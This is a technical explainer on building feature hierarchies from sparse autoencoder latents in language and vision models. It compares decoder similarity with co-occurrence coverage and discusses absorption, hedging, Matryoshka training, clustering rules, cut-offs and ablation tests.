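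Hedging can also hide a relationship. In a toy experiment with 20 concepts and only five latents, two child concepts had latents but their common parent did not. The autoencoder was tied, meaning it used the same vectors for encoding and decoding. Each child latent's decoder vector included some of the parent and a negative amount of the other child, yet all five decoder vectors remained perpendicular to each other. For example, $\mathbf{v}_1+0.5\,\mathbf{u}-0.125\,\mathbf{v}_2$ and $\mathbf{v}_2+0.5\,\mathbf{u}-0.125\,\mathbf{v}_1$ both contain $0.5\,\mathbf{u}$, but their dot product is 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.

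Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 new latents to trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continuing training. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder vector should lose the parts that the new latents represent. They measured how much the old vectors had changed along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the change expected along random directions. Hedging was most severe in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents or fewer and declined with size, but was still present at 65,536 latents.

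In one case, a single latent added to the dictionary came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder vector lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking style sheets and other files. This loss made it a plausible parent, but finding it required training the dictionary twice.

The sparsity setting also affects this mixing. In toy dictionaries with too few latents, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that correlated concepts mixed more severely when L0 was either too low or too high. Some mixing remained even at the best setting. Co-occurrence counts are not comparable across dictionaries with different L0s, and because of this mixing, decoder similarities may not be either.

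A stronger form of merging can remove the child latents altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, but they mean that a shared parent direction replaces the children. They consider inputs that contain *k* children of one parent at once. Separate child latents reconstruct the input exactly but cost $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of each active latent. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $r^2k$, where *r* is the length of each child's own part. The parent latent is cheaper when

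$$\lambda>\frac{r^2k}{k-1}$$

For *r* = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With one active child there is no boundary, because separate child latents incur no more sparsity penalty than the parent latent and have no reconstruction error. This kind of merging is therefore more likely to affect children that often appear together than mutually exclusive ones such as Monday and Tuesday.

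Zhang and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in dictionaries for Pythia 160M. For families of WordNet nouns, they calculated how much better the decoder vectors matched the parent's direction than the children's. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation with the predicted order was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce this correlation.

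The result is weaker evidence for a link between decoder geometry and meaning than the correlations suggest. The researchers chose a different way of calculating a family's direction for each layer, and they adopted the family measure after family size had dominated their preregistered test on individual latents. Hedging also remains a possible explanation. The researchers reject it because encoder and decoder vectors had a median cosine of 0.94, but hedging changes both vectors in the same way, which can leave their cosine high.

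### Pairs with full coverage

If pairs with full coverage are mostly clean, their decoder vectors should be nearly perpendicular. Cao and colleagues measured this in two GPT-2 dictionaries of 24,576 latents, using every pair in which the parent fired each time the child did. The mean absolute cosine was 0.044 in their Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary TopK dictionary, compared with $\sqrt{2/(768\pi)}$, or about 0.029, for random vectors in 768 dimensions. A search by decoder similarity would miss most of these pairs.

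Many pairs with full coverage are not parents and children, so these averages don't show that true parents and children have perpendicular decoder vectors. If a tenth of the pairs had a cosine of 0.3 and the rest were no closer than random vectors, the average would be only 0.056.

Cao and colleagues describe two ways in which unrelated latents reach full coverage. In the first, the supposed parent fires very often, like the dense latent described earlier. Other researchers call this kind of latent a "PCA feature" because its decoder vector lies close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Cao and colleagues took the ten latents that the dense latent covered best and trained a linear probe to detect when each one fired. The dense latent's decoder vector matched these probes poorly, and thousands of other latents in the dictionary matched them better.

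Weak activations can also make the two measures disagree. Latent 1343 responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and it fires whenever latents 7487, 12625 or 15275 fire. Latents 7487 and 12625 respond to narrower cases of the same theme, with 7487 representing "Monday". Latent 15275 responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", and latent 1343 fires only weakly on those words. The decoder vector of 1343 is among the best matches for the probes of its two real children, 7487 and 12625, but a much poorer match for the probe of 15275.

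A feature that fires weakly on another feature's tokens may be a true parent that the child has partly absorbed, or it may be a false parent that fires there by accident. Their decoder vectors are similar if the child has absorbed much of the parent, but not if the firing is accidental.

Comparing decoder vectors can also suggest the wrong parent. The second-best match in the dictionary for the Monday latent's probe was latent 4002, which responds to "Mon" and "Poly" as numerical prefixes. The time latent came third. Latent 4002 probably matched because "Mon" can begin both "Monday" and words with a numerical prefix. A method that relied only on this comparison would classify Monday as a kind of numerical prefix.

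On average, though, higher coverage goes with greater decoder similarity. For 100 randomly chosen latents in TopK dictionaries, Cao and colleagues ranked the 20 latents that each one covered best. Latents with higher coverage were more likely to have a probe that closely matched both their own decoder vector and the proposed parent's. So coverage and decoder similarity can agree for a minority of pairs even when average similarity is low.

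### Matryoshka training

If absorption determines which measure works, training that reduces it should change the answer. The best-known example is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation several times, using the first $m_1$ latents, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

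$$\sum_{m}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Some versions add a sparsity penalty at each level.

Suppose the first level of the toy dictionary contains only the number latent and the second adds the year latent. When the input is a year and there is no absorption, the first-level error is 1, because $\mathbf{v}$ is missing. With full absorption the parent doesn't fire, so the error is 2. With partial absorption it is $1+\alpha^2$. Absorption now increases the first-level error, but a small amount can still reduce the total loss under an L1 penalty because $\alpha^2$ grows slowly at first.

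Bussmann and colleagues compared standard and Matryoshka autoencoders on a toy hierarchy. In the standard autoencoder, the parent latent didn't fire when one of its children was active, a problem the Matryoshka autoencoder avoided. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders and their own Tree SAE, which also uses several levels of reconstruction error, performed better than TopK autoencoders on tests of absorption and splitting.

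The drawback is more hedging, as Chanin and colleagues point out in *Feature Hedging*, because the first levels act as very narrow dictionaries. In the toy case, the number latent would tilt towards years, to about $0.97\,\mathbf{u}+0.23\,\mathbf{v}$. If the year latent then adds only what the first level fails to reconstruct, its decoder vector is perpendicular to the parent's, so decoder similarity would be 0. The parent still fires on every year, so coverage would be 1, and both values would match those of a clean dictionary.

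Coverage should be the better measure within a Matryoshka dictionary. In a standard dictionary, decoder similarity should find more of the parents that absorption stops from firing with their children, provided that the child's vector contains enough of the parent's meaning. Bussmann and colleagues used a firing-based measure to draw their trees, which fits this prediction. The cosine of 0.044 in the Tree SAE, compared with 0.060 for TopK, is also consistent with it, but the difference is small and the Tree SAE forces its assigned pairs to have full coverage.

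Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also tried to balance hedging against absorption. The two push the parent's encoder vector in opposite directions, so the right mixture might cancel out. They multiplied the error at the inner levels by a coefficient, where 0 gives a standard autoencoder and 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka one. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a coefficient of 0.25 produced almost clean latents.

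In a five-level dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, they made each level's coefficient a fixed fraction of the next level's. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on several benchmarks and kept absorption low. They don't expect one setting to suit every latent, so a single dictionary may still contain absorbed, hedged and clean pairs.

Coverage also needs checking even after such training. In a Matryoshka dictionary, Cao and colleagues found a latent that fired on about 98% of an unrelated latent's tokens, again because of faint activations. Testing both measures directly would require data with a known hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) can generate such data using forests of features, where a child fires only when its parent does and siblings can be made mutually exclusive.

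### What each combination can mean

Each combination of high and low values fits more than one relationship. For instance, low coverage doesn't always mean absorption. Under TopK, a parent may be inactive only because other latents have higher pre-activations. The last column gives a further check that could help distinguish the possibilities.

| Decoder similarity | Coverage | What the pair may be | Further check |
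|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A parent and child from different dictionaries, a partly absorbed child, or two near-copies | Base rates, which are about equal for near-copies |
| High | Low | A fully absorbed child, two siblings that have absorbed the same parent, or a combined concept and one of its parts | Whether a latent in a smaller dictionary covers both |
| Low | High | A clean parent and child, a dense latent and almost any other, or a pair linked by faint activations | The parent's base rate and its strength on the child's tokens |
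| Low | Low | Unrelated latents, or an absorbed child whose own part is much larger than its parent's, like "short" | A probe for the parent concept, followed by ablation |

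## How thresholds and clustering rules shape the tree

Calling a similarity high or low requires a cut-off, and turning thousands of pairwise similarities into a tree requires a rule for combining them. Changing the cut-off or the rule can change the tree even when the similarities stay the same.

### Three linkage rules for the same four latents

Agglomerative clustering starts with every latent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no two are as similar as the cut-off. Once a group has several members, a linkage rule defines how similar it is to another group. Single linkage uses the similarity of the most similar pair of latents with one from each group, complete linkage uses that of the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

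An absorbed family shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a parent P has a cosine of 0.71 with each of three children, A, B and C, and the children have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. With a cut-off of 0.6, all three rules begin by merging P with one child, say A. They differ on what happens next:

| Linkage | Similarity of {P, A} to B | Similarity of {P, A, B} to C | Result at a cut-off of 0.6 |
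|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.71 | 0.71 | All four together |
| Average | (0.71 + 0.50)/2 ≈ 0.60 | (0.71 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.57 | P with A and B, C alone |
| Complete | 0.50 | not reached | P with A, B and C each alone |

At a cut-off of 0.75, none of the rules joins anything, and at 0.45 every rule joins all four. Average linkage only narrowly passes the 0.6 cut-off, with an exact value of 0.604. At 0.61, average linkage would give the same result as complete linkage.

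The choice of A to join first is also arbitrary, because P is equally similar to all three children and software typically breaks such a tie by taking the first pair in its list. Which child average linkage leaves out and which one complete linkage keeps could therefore depend on the order of that list. Real cosines are rarely exactly equal, but a difference in the third decimal place is enough to decide which child joins first, and retraining the autoencoder could reverse that difference.

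Single linkage finds the whole family here, but it can also join latents that have nothing in common. For example, if five decoder vectors lie in a plane, each 45 degrees from the next, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. At a cut-off of 0.6, single linkage puts all five in one group, although the first and last point in opposite directions. SAE stitching links every pair above a cut-off and then takes the connected groups, which amounts to single linkage. Clarke and colleagues did the same with Jaccard similarity, but they limited group size, which kept such chains from growing indefinitely.

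HDBSCAN also builds on single linkage, but it changes the distances first. It gives each latent a core distance, which is the distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour. The new distance between two latents is the largest of their original distance and their two core distances. Suppose *m* is 3, the original distance is one minus the cosine, and no other latents are nearby. Each child's third nearest neighbour is a sibling, so its core distance is 0.5. The distance between parent and child therefore rises from 0.29 to 0.5, the same as the distance between siblings, so the parent is no longer closer to each child than its siblings are.

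A second setting, the minimum cluster size, determines which groups HDBSCAN can form. With a minimum of 3, a parent and its only child can't form a cluster by themselves, so both latents may be labeled as noise. For the last layer of GPT-2 Small, some settings left more than 90% of latents unclustered.

The choice of method can determine whether any groups appear. O'Neill and colleagues reordered the decoder matrices of their dictionaries by two methods that should have placed related latents next to each other, but they saw no meaningful clusters, even though co-occurrence had sorted latents from the same dictionaries into families. The decoder vectors or the reordering methods could explain this, and trying several clustering algorithms would help to tell which.

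### Why a merge tree is not a feature tree

If agglomerative clustering continues until one group remains, its merges form a tree called a dendrogram. Unlike a feature tree, a dendrogram has latents only at its leaves. Every inner node is a group that the algorithm made by merging two smaller ones, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents gives a dendrogram with 16,383 inner nodes. In the example, P is a leaf alongside A, B and C, even though it is their parent.

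The levels of a dendrogram can also mislead. Average linkage merges two groups at a time, so it joins P with A, then adds B, and then C. The extra levels make A look more closely related to P than C is, even though A and C have the same cosine with P.

To turn the dendrogram into a feature tree, a researcher has to choose one latent to represent each group. One option is the latent closest to the group's average decoder vector. This rule correctly picks P in the full family of four, where P has a cosine of 0.93 with the average and each child has 0.81. But if absorption has left the dictionary without a general latent, the same rule makes one of the siblings the parent, so the Tuesday latent might be placed above the other weekdays.

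### Choosing a parent by coverage

Coverage is directional, so it can place latents at the inner nodes, but it often gives a latent too many candidate parents. In an invented example, a latent for years fires on 50 of 1,000 tokens. Its candidate parents are a dense latent with no clear meaning, a partial duplicate of the year latent, and the latent for numbers, which misses a few of those 50 tokens because of absorption.

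| Candidate parent | Tokens | Shared with child | Coverage | Coverage ÷ base rate | Coverage − base rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense latent | 600 | 49 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Numbers | 250 | 47 | 0.94 | 3.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Partial duplicate | 60 | 35 | 0.70 | 11.7 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

A coverage cut-off of 0.6 gives the year latent three parents, so the result is not a tree. A cut-off of 0.9 leaves two parents, and a cut-off of 0.95 leaves only the dense latent. No cut-off leaves the number latent as the only parent.

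Keeping only the candidate with the highest coverage guarantees each child a single parent, but it favours latents that fire often. Cao and colleagues consider this bias and sensitivity to settings the two main weaknesses of coverage. The bias is strongest for children that have no true parent in the dictionary. If such a child fires on 100 tokens, an unrelated latent that fires on 20% of all tokens will cover about 20 of them by chance, while one that fires on 1% will cover about one. Even among 16,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, the highest chance coverage would typically be only six or seven tokens. Nearly every child without a true parent would therefore attach to the dense latent, giving a tree with hardly any depth in which a few parents have very many children.

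The corrections in the table choose different parents:

- **A ceiling on base rate** selects the number latent if the ceiling is 50%. At 20% it excludes numbers too and leaves the duplicate.
- **Dividing by the base rate** selects the duplicate, because it is the rarest candidate.
- **Subtracting the base rate** selects the number latent, but only by 0.69 to 0.64.
- **Phi** selects the duplicate, whose base rate is closest to the child's.

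Another option is to take the rarest latent whose coverage is above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.9 selects the number latent, and a cut-off of 0.6 selects the duplicate. The rule removes the advantage of dense latents but makes the choice of cut-off more important.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* combines several of these corrections. Its authors extracted parent-child links from a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on the embeddings that a Gemini model produces for whole texts. They counted firings on about 90 million texts, with an activation threshold of 0.05. A link had to meet these conditions:

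- Both latents fire together on at least 100 texts, and the parent fires on more texts than the child.
- Coverage is at least 0.7, even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval.
- The child fires on at most half of the parent's texts, which rules out near-copies.
- Coverage is at least five times the parent's base rate.

The confidence interval makes the test stricter for rare children. A child that fires on 200 texts needs a parent that covers at least 153 of them, or about 77%, while a child that fires on 10,000 texts needs a parent that covers only about 71%. The last condition rules out any parent that fires on more than 20% of texts. This would exclude the number latent in the invented example, but the condition matters less in a dictionary where the average latent fires on at most 0.1% of texts.

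These conditions produced 154,316 links, many of them between latents two or more levels apart. The researchers removed any link between two latents that were also connected in two steps through a third, which left 114,762 links. For example, a link from food to cheddar would be removed if food linked to cheese and cheese to cheddar. Some latents may still have several parents, and a shortcut such as food to cheddar remains if one of the intermediate links just missed a cut-off. The paper's diagrams for food and music each show a tree of 33 latents and 32 links, but the researchers selected those branches by hand from the larger graph.

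### Spanning trees

A maximum spanning tree avoids both the arbitrary levels of a dendrogram and the multiple links left by a cut-off. One way to build it is to add links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop. For *n* latents this leaves *n* − 1 links. Only the order of the similarities matters, so Jaccard similarity and the Dice coefficient give the same tree because they rank pairs in the same order.

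For the four latents from the start of this section, the procedure links P to A, B and C and then rejects all the links between siblings. It recovers the family correctly despite the ties. Deleting every link in the spanning tree below a cut-off would leave exactly the groups that single linkage finds, but the tree also records which latents are directly linked.

The method still connects every latent to another, even when no suitable parent exists. If P were missing, the tree would link the three siblings to each other. If each link then pointed from the more frequent latent to the rarer one, at least one sibling would become the parent of another.

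The choice of weight matters most when the hierarchy has more than two levels. Suppose a latent for food fires on 1,000 texts, one for cheese on 100 of those, and one for cheddar on 10 of the cheese texts. With the overlap coefficient all three pairs score 1, so any two of the three links form a maximum spanning tree:

| Links kept | Result when links point to the rarer latent |
|---|---|
| Food–cheese, cheese–cheddar | The correct chain |
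| Food–cheese, food–cheddar | Cheese and cheddar as siblings |
| Food–cheddar, cheese–cheddar | Cheddar with two parents |

Jaccard similarity is 0.1 for food and cheese, 0.1 for cheese and cheddar, and 0.01 for food and cheddar, so the tree keeps the correct chain. In a perfectly nested lineage, the Jaccard similarity of grandparent and grandchild is the product of the two steps between them, so it is always the lowest of the three. The same is true of phi. Both measures work poorly for comparing a true parent with a partial duplicate, but they put the levels of a perfectly nested lineage in the right order.

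A spanning tree also discards genuine links, because a concept that belongs under two headings can keep both links only if no other path connects the two headings. The feature-families algorithm recovers some of these links by removing the parents and building the tree again. O'Neill and colleagues found that the first two or three rounds mainly added smaller families. The number of new families fell steeply after the third round, which they attribute to how few pairs score above their co-occurrence cut-off of 0.1. A lower cut-off would leave more links for later rounds, including more that are due to chance.

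### The same cut-off in different dictionaries

A cut-off that suits one dictionary may not suit another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* provides the most detailed evidence. It tests whether latents in small dictionaries have counterparts in larger ones. Its theory is that a model's representations consist of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. A latent is persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. The researchers match latents one to one, making as many pairs as possible above the cut-off. They use two measures of similarity, the cosine of the decoder vectors and the correlation between the latents' activation strengths across inputs.

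The main tests use real embeddings, but the researchers also ran simulations on artificial data, where every input combines exactly eight concepts. In the flat version, the eight come from a pool of 4,096 concepts. In the hierarchical version, there are 1,024 families of one parent and two children, and each input contains the parent and one child from four families. The autoencoders used TopK with *k* = 8 and ranged from 128 latents to one per concept. In the main setting, with a cut-off of 0.8, the shares of persistent latents were:

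| Data | Similarity measure | Persistent latents |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Activation correlation | 93.6–96.1%, depending on dictionary size |
| Hierarchical | Activation correlation | 91.9–99.1%, depending on dictionary size |
| Hierarchical | Decoder similarity | 61.5% with 128 latents, rising to 91.8% with 2,048 |

Some of the rise in the last row could come from the definition, since a latent in the smallest dictionary needs a match in five larger ones and a latent in the dictionary of 2,048 needs only one. This requirement doesn't explain the gap between the two measures, because it also applies to activation correlation.

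The paper's mathematics suggests a reason for the gap. Let $\mathbf{a}_p$ and $\mathbf{a}_c$ be the directions of a parent and child concept, and $z_p$ and $z_c$ their strengths. If the child never occurs without the parent, then for any $\lambda\geq 0$

$$z_p\,\mathbf{a}_p+z_c\,\mathbf{a}_c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p+z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c-\lambda\,\mathbf{a}_p)$$

The right-hand side describes a dictionary in which the parent latent fires more strongly whenever the child is present, and the child's decoder vector subtracts the excess. Both latents fire on the same inputs as before. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it does not favor one value of $\lambda$ over another.

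If the two concepts' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the child's decoder vectors in the $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ dictionaries have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. They match at a cut-off of 0.7 but not at 0.8, although the latents fire on the same inputs. In the $\lambda=1$ dictionary, the cosine between the parent and child is −0.71, so no positive cut-off on decoder similarity would link them, even though coverage is 1.

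On real embeddings, the difference between the measures was reversed. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, and used a cut-off of 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents were persistent by decoder similarity for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron, compared with 59.7% and 66.4% by activation correlation. The activation figures may be slightly low because the researchers compared only a shortlist of candidate pairs. A cut-off of 0.7 also may not be equally strict for a cosine and a correlation.

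Lowering the cut-off can greatly increase the number of matches. When the researchers compared the largest Gemini dictionary with the largest Nemotron one by activation correlation, they found about 11,000 matches (8% of the latents) at a cut-off of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5.

A lower cut-off can also reduce the number of matches. In a stricter version of the test, two latents match only if neither has another partner above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can give one of them a second partner, so the pair no longer matches. A tree-building rule that accepts a child only when it has exactly one candidate parent would lose children in the same way.

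Coverage varies between dictionaries too. For each dictionary, the researchers found the latent that best detected words starting with "a" and measured how often it fired on words with particular two-letter beginnings:

| Latents in dictionary | *k* | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

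These figures are similar to coverage, but they count words instead of a child latent's firings. The 2,048-latent dictionary has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which has absorbed some of the "a" direction. If coverage is close to the figures in the table, a cut-off of 0.5 would give the "a" latent none of those three as children, 0.3 would give it two and 0.2 would give it all three. In the 131,072-latent dictionary, any of these cut-offs would link all four beginnings to "a".

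Sparsity explains much of this pattern. When the researchers raised *k* in the smaller dictionaries to match the largest, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared. So if a tree seems to lose its general latents as the dictionary grows, *k* may be too low.

Decoder similarity also changed with dictionary size. The median cosine across the latents chosen for "a" and its two-letter beginnings fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. A cut-off that groups these latents in the smaller dictionary could leave most of them separate in the larger one.

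### Checks on a finished tree

The simplest check is to rebuild the tree at several cut-offs and record which links survive, what share of latents have a parent, and how many children the largest parent has. The total number of links is not enough, because a tree can lose some links and gain others. If a small increase in the cut-off removes half of one parent's children, that branch is only as reliable as the choice of cut-off.

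Trees built across three dictionaries allow a similar check that needs no cut-off. A latent in the largest dictionary should have the same closest match in the smallest whether a researcher finds it directly or through the middle dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two routes for dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. The resulting groups sometimes agreed perfectly, but nearly all the groups that did had three latents or fewer. For the rest, the overlap mostly ranged from 0 to 0.6.

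In one of their examples, a latent for luminous blue variables, a kind of star, was the closest match for latents about Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models and Lyman-break galaxies. The match is obviously false, since the three topics have little in common except their abbreviations, LBV, LTB and LBG. A rule that always accepts the closest match would make the LTB and LBG latents children of the LBV latent.

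Comparing the tree with one built from shuffled data shows how many links could arise by chance. For co-occurrence, a researcher can shift each latent's record of firings by a different random number of tokens, wrapping the end round to the start. This keeps each latent's base rate and its tendency to fire in bursts, but breaks the alignment between latents. The researcher then has to rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of parent, because picking the best of thousands of candidates raises the scores even in random data. If the real data gives 5,000 links and the shifted data gives 500, about a tenth of the real links could be coincidences. The comparison won't flag a dense latent whose coverage is well above chance, so the largest parents need to be inspected separately.

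The equivalent for decoder similarity between two dictionaries is to apply one random rotation to all the vectors of one dictionary. This preserves the clusters within each dictionary but destroys any relationship between the two. It is a stricter comparison than independent random vectors, which have no clusters.

Retraining with another seed is the most expensive check, but it tests whether the latents themselves are stable. The researchers behind *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries and matched the copies by decoder similarity at 0.7:

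| Latents in dictionary | Matched in the retrained copy | Persistent in the original | Persistent in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

In the largest of the three, the share of persistent latents barely changed, even though almost half of the latents had no match in the copy. Two trees can therefore have nearly identical statistics but contain different latents, which is another reason to compare individual links.

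A link survives retraining only if both of its latents do. For a tree that takes parents from the dictionary of 4,096 and children from the dictionary of 32,768, about 0.870 × 0.545 = 47% of links would keep both latents, if the two survive independently. Even when both survive, the retrained dictionaries might link them differently.

Training dictionaries with more seeds gives more latents a match, but the gains come slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents that differed only in their seed, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine, so links between frequent latents should be the most reproducible.

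Keeping only the links that recur would also remove some meaningful latents. In one of these dictionaries, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted well when it would fire. Its counterpart in another dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A link to the first latent would fail this check even if it identified the right parent.

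## Which measure predicts the effects of ablation

Calling one latent the causal parent of another can mean three things. Each needs its own test, and a pair of latents can pass one test and fail the others. Researchers can remove the parent's contribution to an activation, run the encoder again and check whether the child still fires. They can ablate the two latents separately and compare the changes in the model's output. Or they can ablate a latent at one point in the model and measure a different latent later in the model.

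The most direct way to compare decoder similarity with co-occurrence would be to build a tree with each measure from the same dictionary, find the child features that the two trees assign to different parents, and ablate each candidate parent. None of the ablation studies below did this, so their evidence is indirect.

### Removing the parent and encoding again

Suppose the parent fires with strength $f_p$. Ablating it subtracts $f_p\,\mathbf{d}_p$ from the activation, so the child's score changes by

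$$\Delta s_c=-f_p\,(\mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_p)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_c$ is the child's encoder vector and $\mathbf{d}_p$ is the parent's decoder vector. This is exact for the score itself, before a ReLU or TopK determines whether the child fires. Coverage matters here only because a parent that isn't firing has no contribution to remove. Decoder similarity doesn't appear in the formula at all, since it compares $\mathbf{d}_p$ with the child's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector.

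Cao and colleagues derive that a child's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_c$ settles near $\mathbf{d}_c-k\,\mathbf{d}_p$, where $k$ is the pair's decoder similarity. If so, $\mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_p$ should be close to zero for a true parent and child. For example, with a $k$ of 0.05 and a parent firing at strength 10, ablating the parent would lower the child's score by 0.5 if the child's encoder vector equalled its decoder vector, but would leave the score unchanged if the encoder vector were $\mathbf{d}_c-k\,\mathbf{d}_p$. The derivation has a gap, though. It sets the gradients of the reconstruction error to zero, which fixes only each encoder vector's dot product with the direction of the child's concept, so many other encoder vectors would also satisfy the condition.

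A simpler argument gives the same result without involving hierarchy. Suppose an activation is $f_p\,\mathbf{d}_p+f_c\,\mathbf{d}_c$ and the encoder keeps recovering both strengths exactly as $f_p$ varies. Then the child's score can't depend on $f_p$, so $\mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_p$ must be zero. The latents with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier two-dimensional example meet this condition, although neither is more general than the other. The toy parent and child for numbers and years also meet it, with or without absorption. If a child keeps firing after its parent is removed, that is mostly evidence that the encoder is well trained, and only weak evidence about whether the link is correct.

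A change in the child's firing can be misleading too. Under TopK, removing the parent lets the latent with the next highest score become active, whether it is a child of the parent or unrelated. Comparing scores before the TopK step avoids this problem.

In a Tree SAE, ablating a parent lowers its score to about zero, and the autoencoder's architecture switches off any child whose assigned parent is inactive. Every child would then appear to depend on its parent, whether or not the language model connects the two concepts.

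The test is more informative when the parent comes from a smaller dictionary, because training never adjusted the child's encoder vector to that parent. In the earlier case, a small dictionary has one latent for numbers, and a large one has a latent for each of three equally common kinds of number. When the input is a year, the small dictionary's latent contributes the average of the three kinds of activation. If the year latent scores zero on the other two kinds and has no encoder bias, subtracting this average lowers its activation by a third.

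With $n$ kinds instead of three, the drop is $1/n$. Removing a parent with ten equally common children would reduce each child's activation by only a tenth, while removing a near-copy would reduce it to zero. Choosing the parent whose removal affects the child most would therefore favour near-copies over more general latents, as Jaccard similarity does.

### Comparing effects on the output

The effect of an ablation on the model's output depends on everything that happens after the ablated layer. For a small change, a linear approximation is often reasonable. Let $y$ be one of the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to the activation. Ablating latent $i$ then changes the logit by approximately

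$$\Delta y\approx-f_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The two measures relate to different parts of this formula. Latents with similar decoder vectors have similar values of $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, so removing them has the same kind of effect. Co-occurrence measures whether two latents are active on the same tokens, and so whether removing either one has an effect there.

If the gradients for different logits pointed equally in all directions, the correlation between two latents' effects per unit of activation would equal their decoder similarity. At a similarity of 0.71, one latent's effects would account for about half of the variation in the other's. Real gradients point mostly in the directions that later layers use, so two latents with similar decoder vectors can still differ in the part that affects the output.

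In the toy dictionary without absorption, ablating the number latent on a year removes only "number", and ablating the year latent removes only what distinguishes years. With full absorption, the number latent doesn't fire on years, so ablating it does nothing, and ablating the year latent removes both. Decoder similarity correctly indicates that ablating the absorbing child has the kind of effect associated with the parent, and coverage correctly indicates whether ablating the parent has any effect on the child's tokens.

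#### Matching latents in separately trained dictionaries

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the two measures as predictors of ablation effects. The latents come from autoencoders trained on DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. In each of three settings, five autoencoders differed only in their random seed. The study paired latents from different autoencoders one to one to maximize total decoder similarity. It then ablated the two latents of each pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output on the same images. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

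At the ablated layer itself, before any later computation, the same error has a simple formula:

$$1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is decoder similarity, $\rho$ is activation similarity across all patches, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The two similarities appear only as a product, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. If $r$ is 1, the error is 0.25 or less only when $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. Also at $r = 1$, two latents with identical decoder vectors and an activation similarity of 0.5 have an error of 1, the same error as ablating nothing.

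Li confirmed that firing patterns matter by copying each autoencoder and swapping the encoder vectors and biases among the copy's latents. Each latent in the copy had the same decoder vector as its original but fired on different patches. None of the 640 pairs of original and copied latents passed, even though each pair had a decoder similarity of 1.

Of the ordinary pairs, 12% passed in the first setting, 41% in the second and 70% in the third. Every pair that passed had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both its decoder vectors and its encoder vectors, but in the first setting 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 failed. The best simple rule based on these two similarities required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96, far stricter than the 0.7 used for stitching GPT-2 dictionaries.

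The next table compares several rules on images that were not used for training or for choosing thresholds. Each figure is the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs.

| Basis of prediction | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder and encoder cosines | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Activation similarity alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Relative size of activations alone | 1,102 | 594 | 328 |
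| Full formula, with $c$ set to 1 | 33 | 54 | 37 |
| Full formula | 42 | 27 | 28 |

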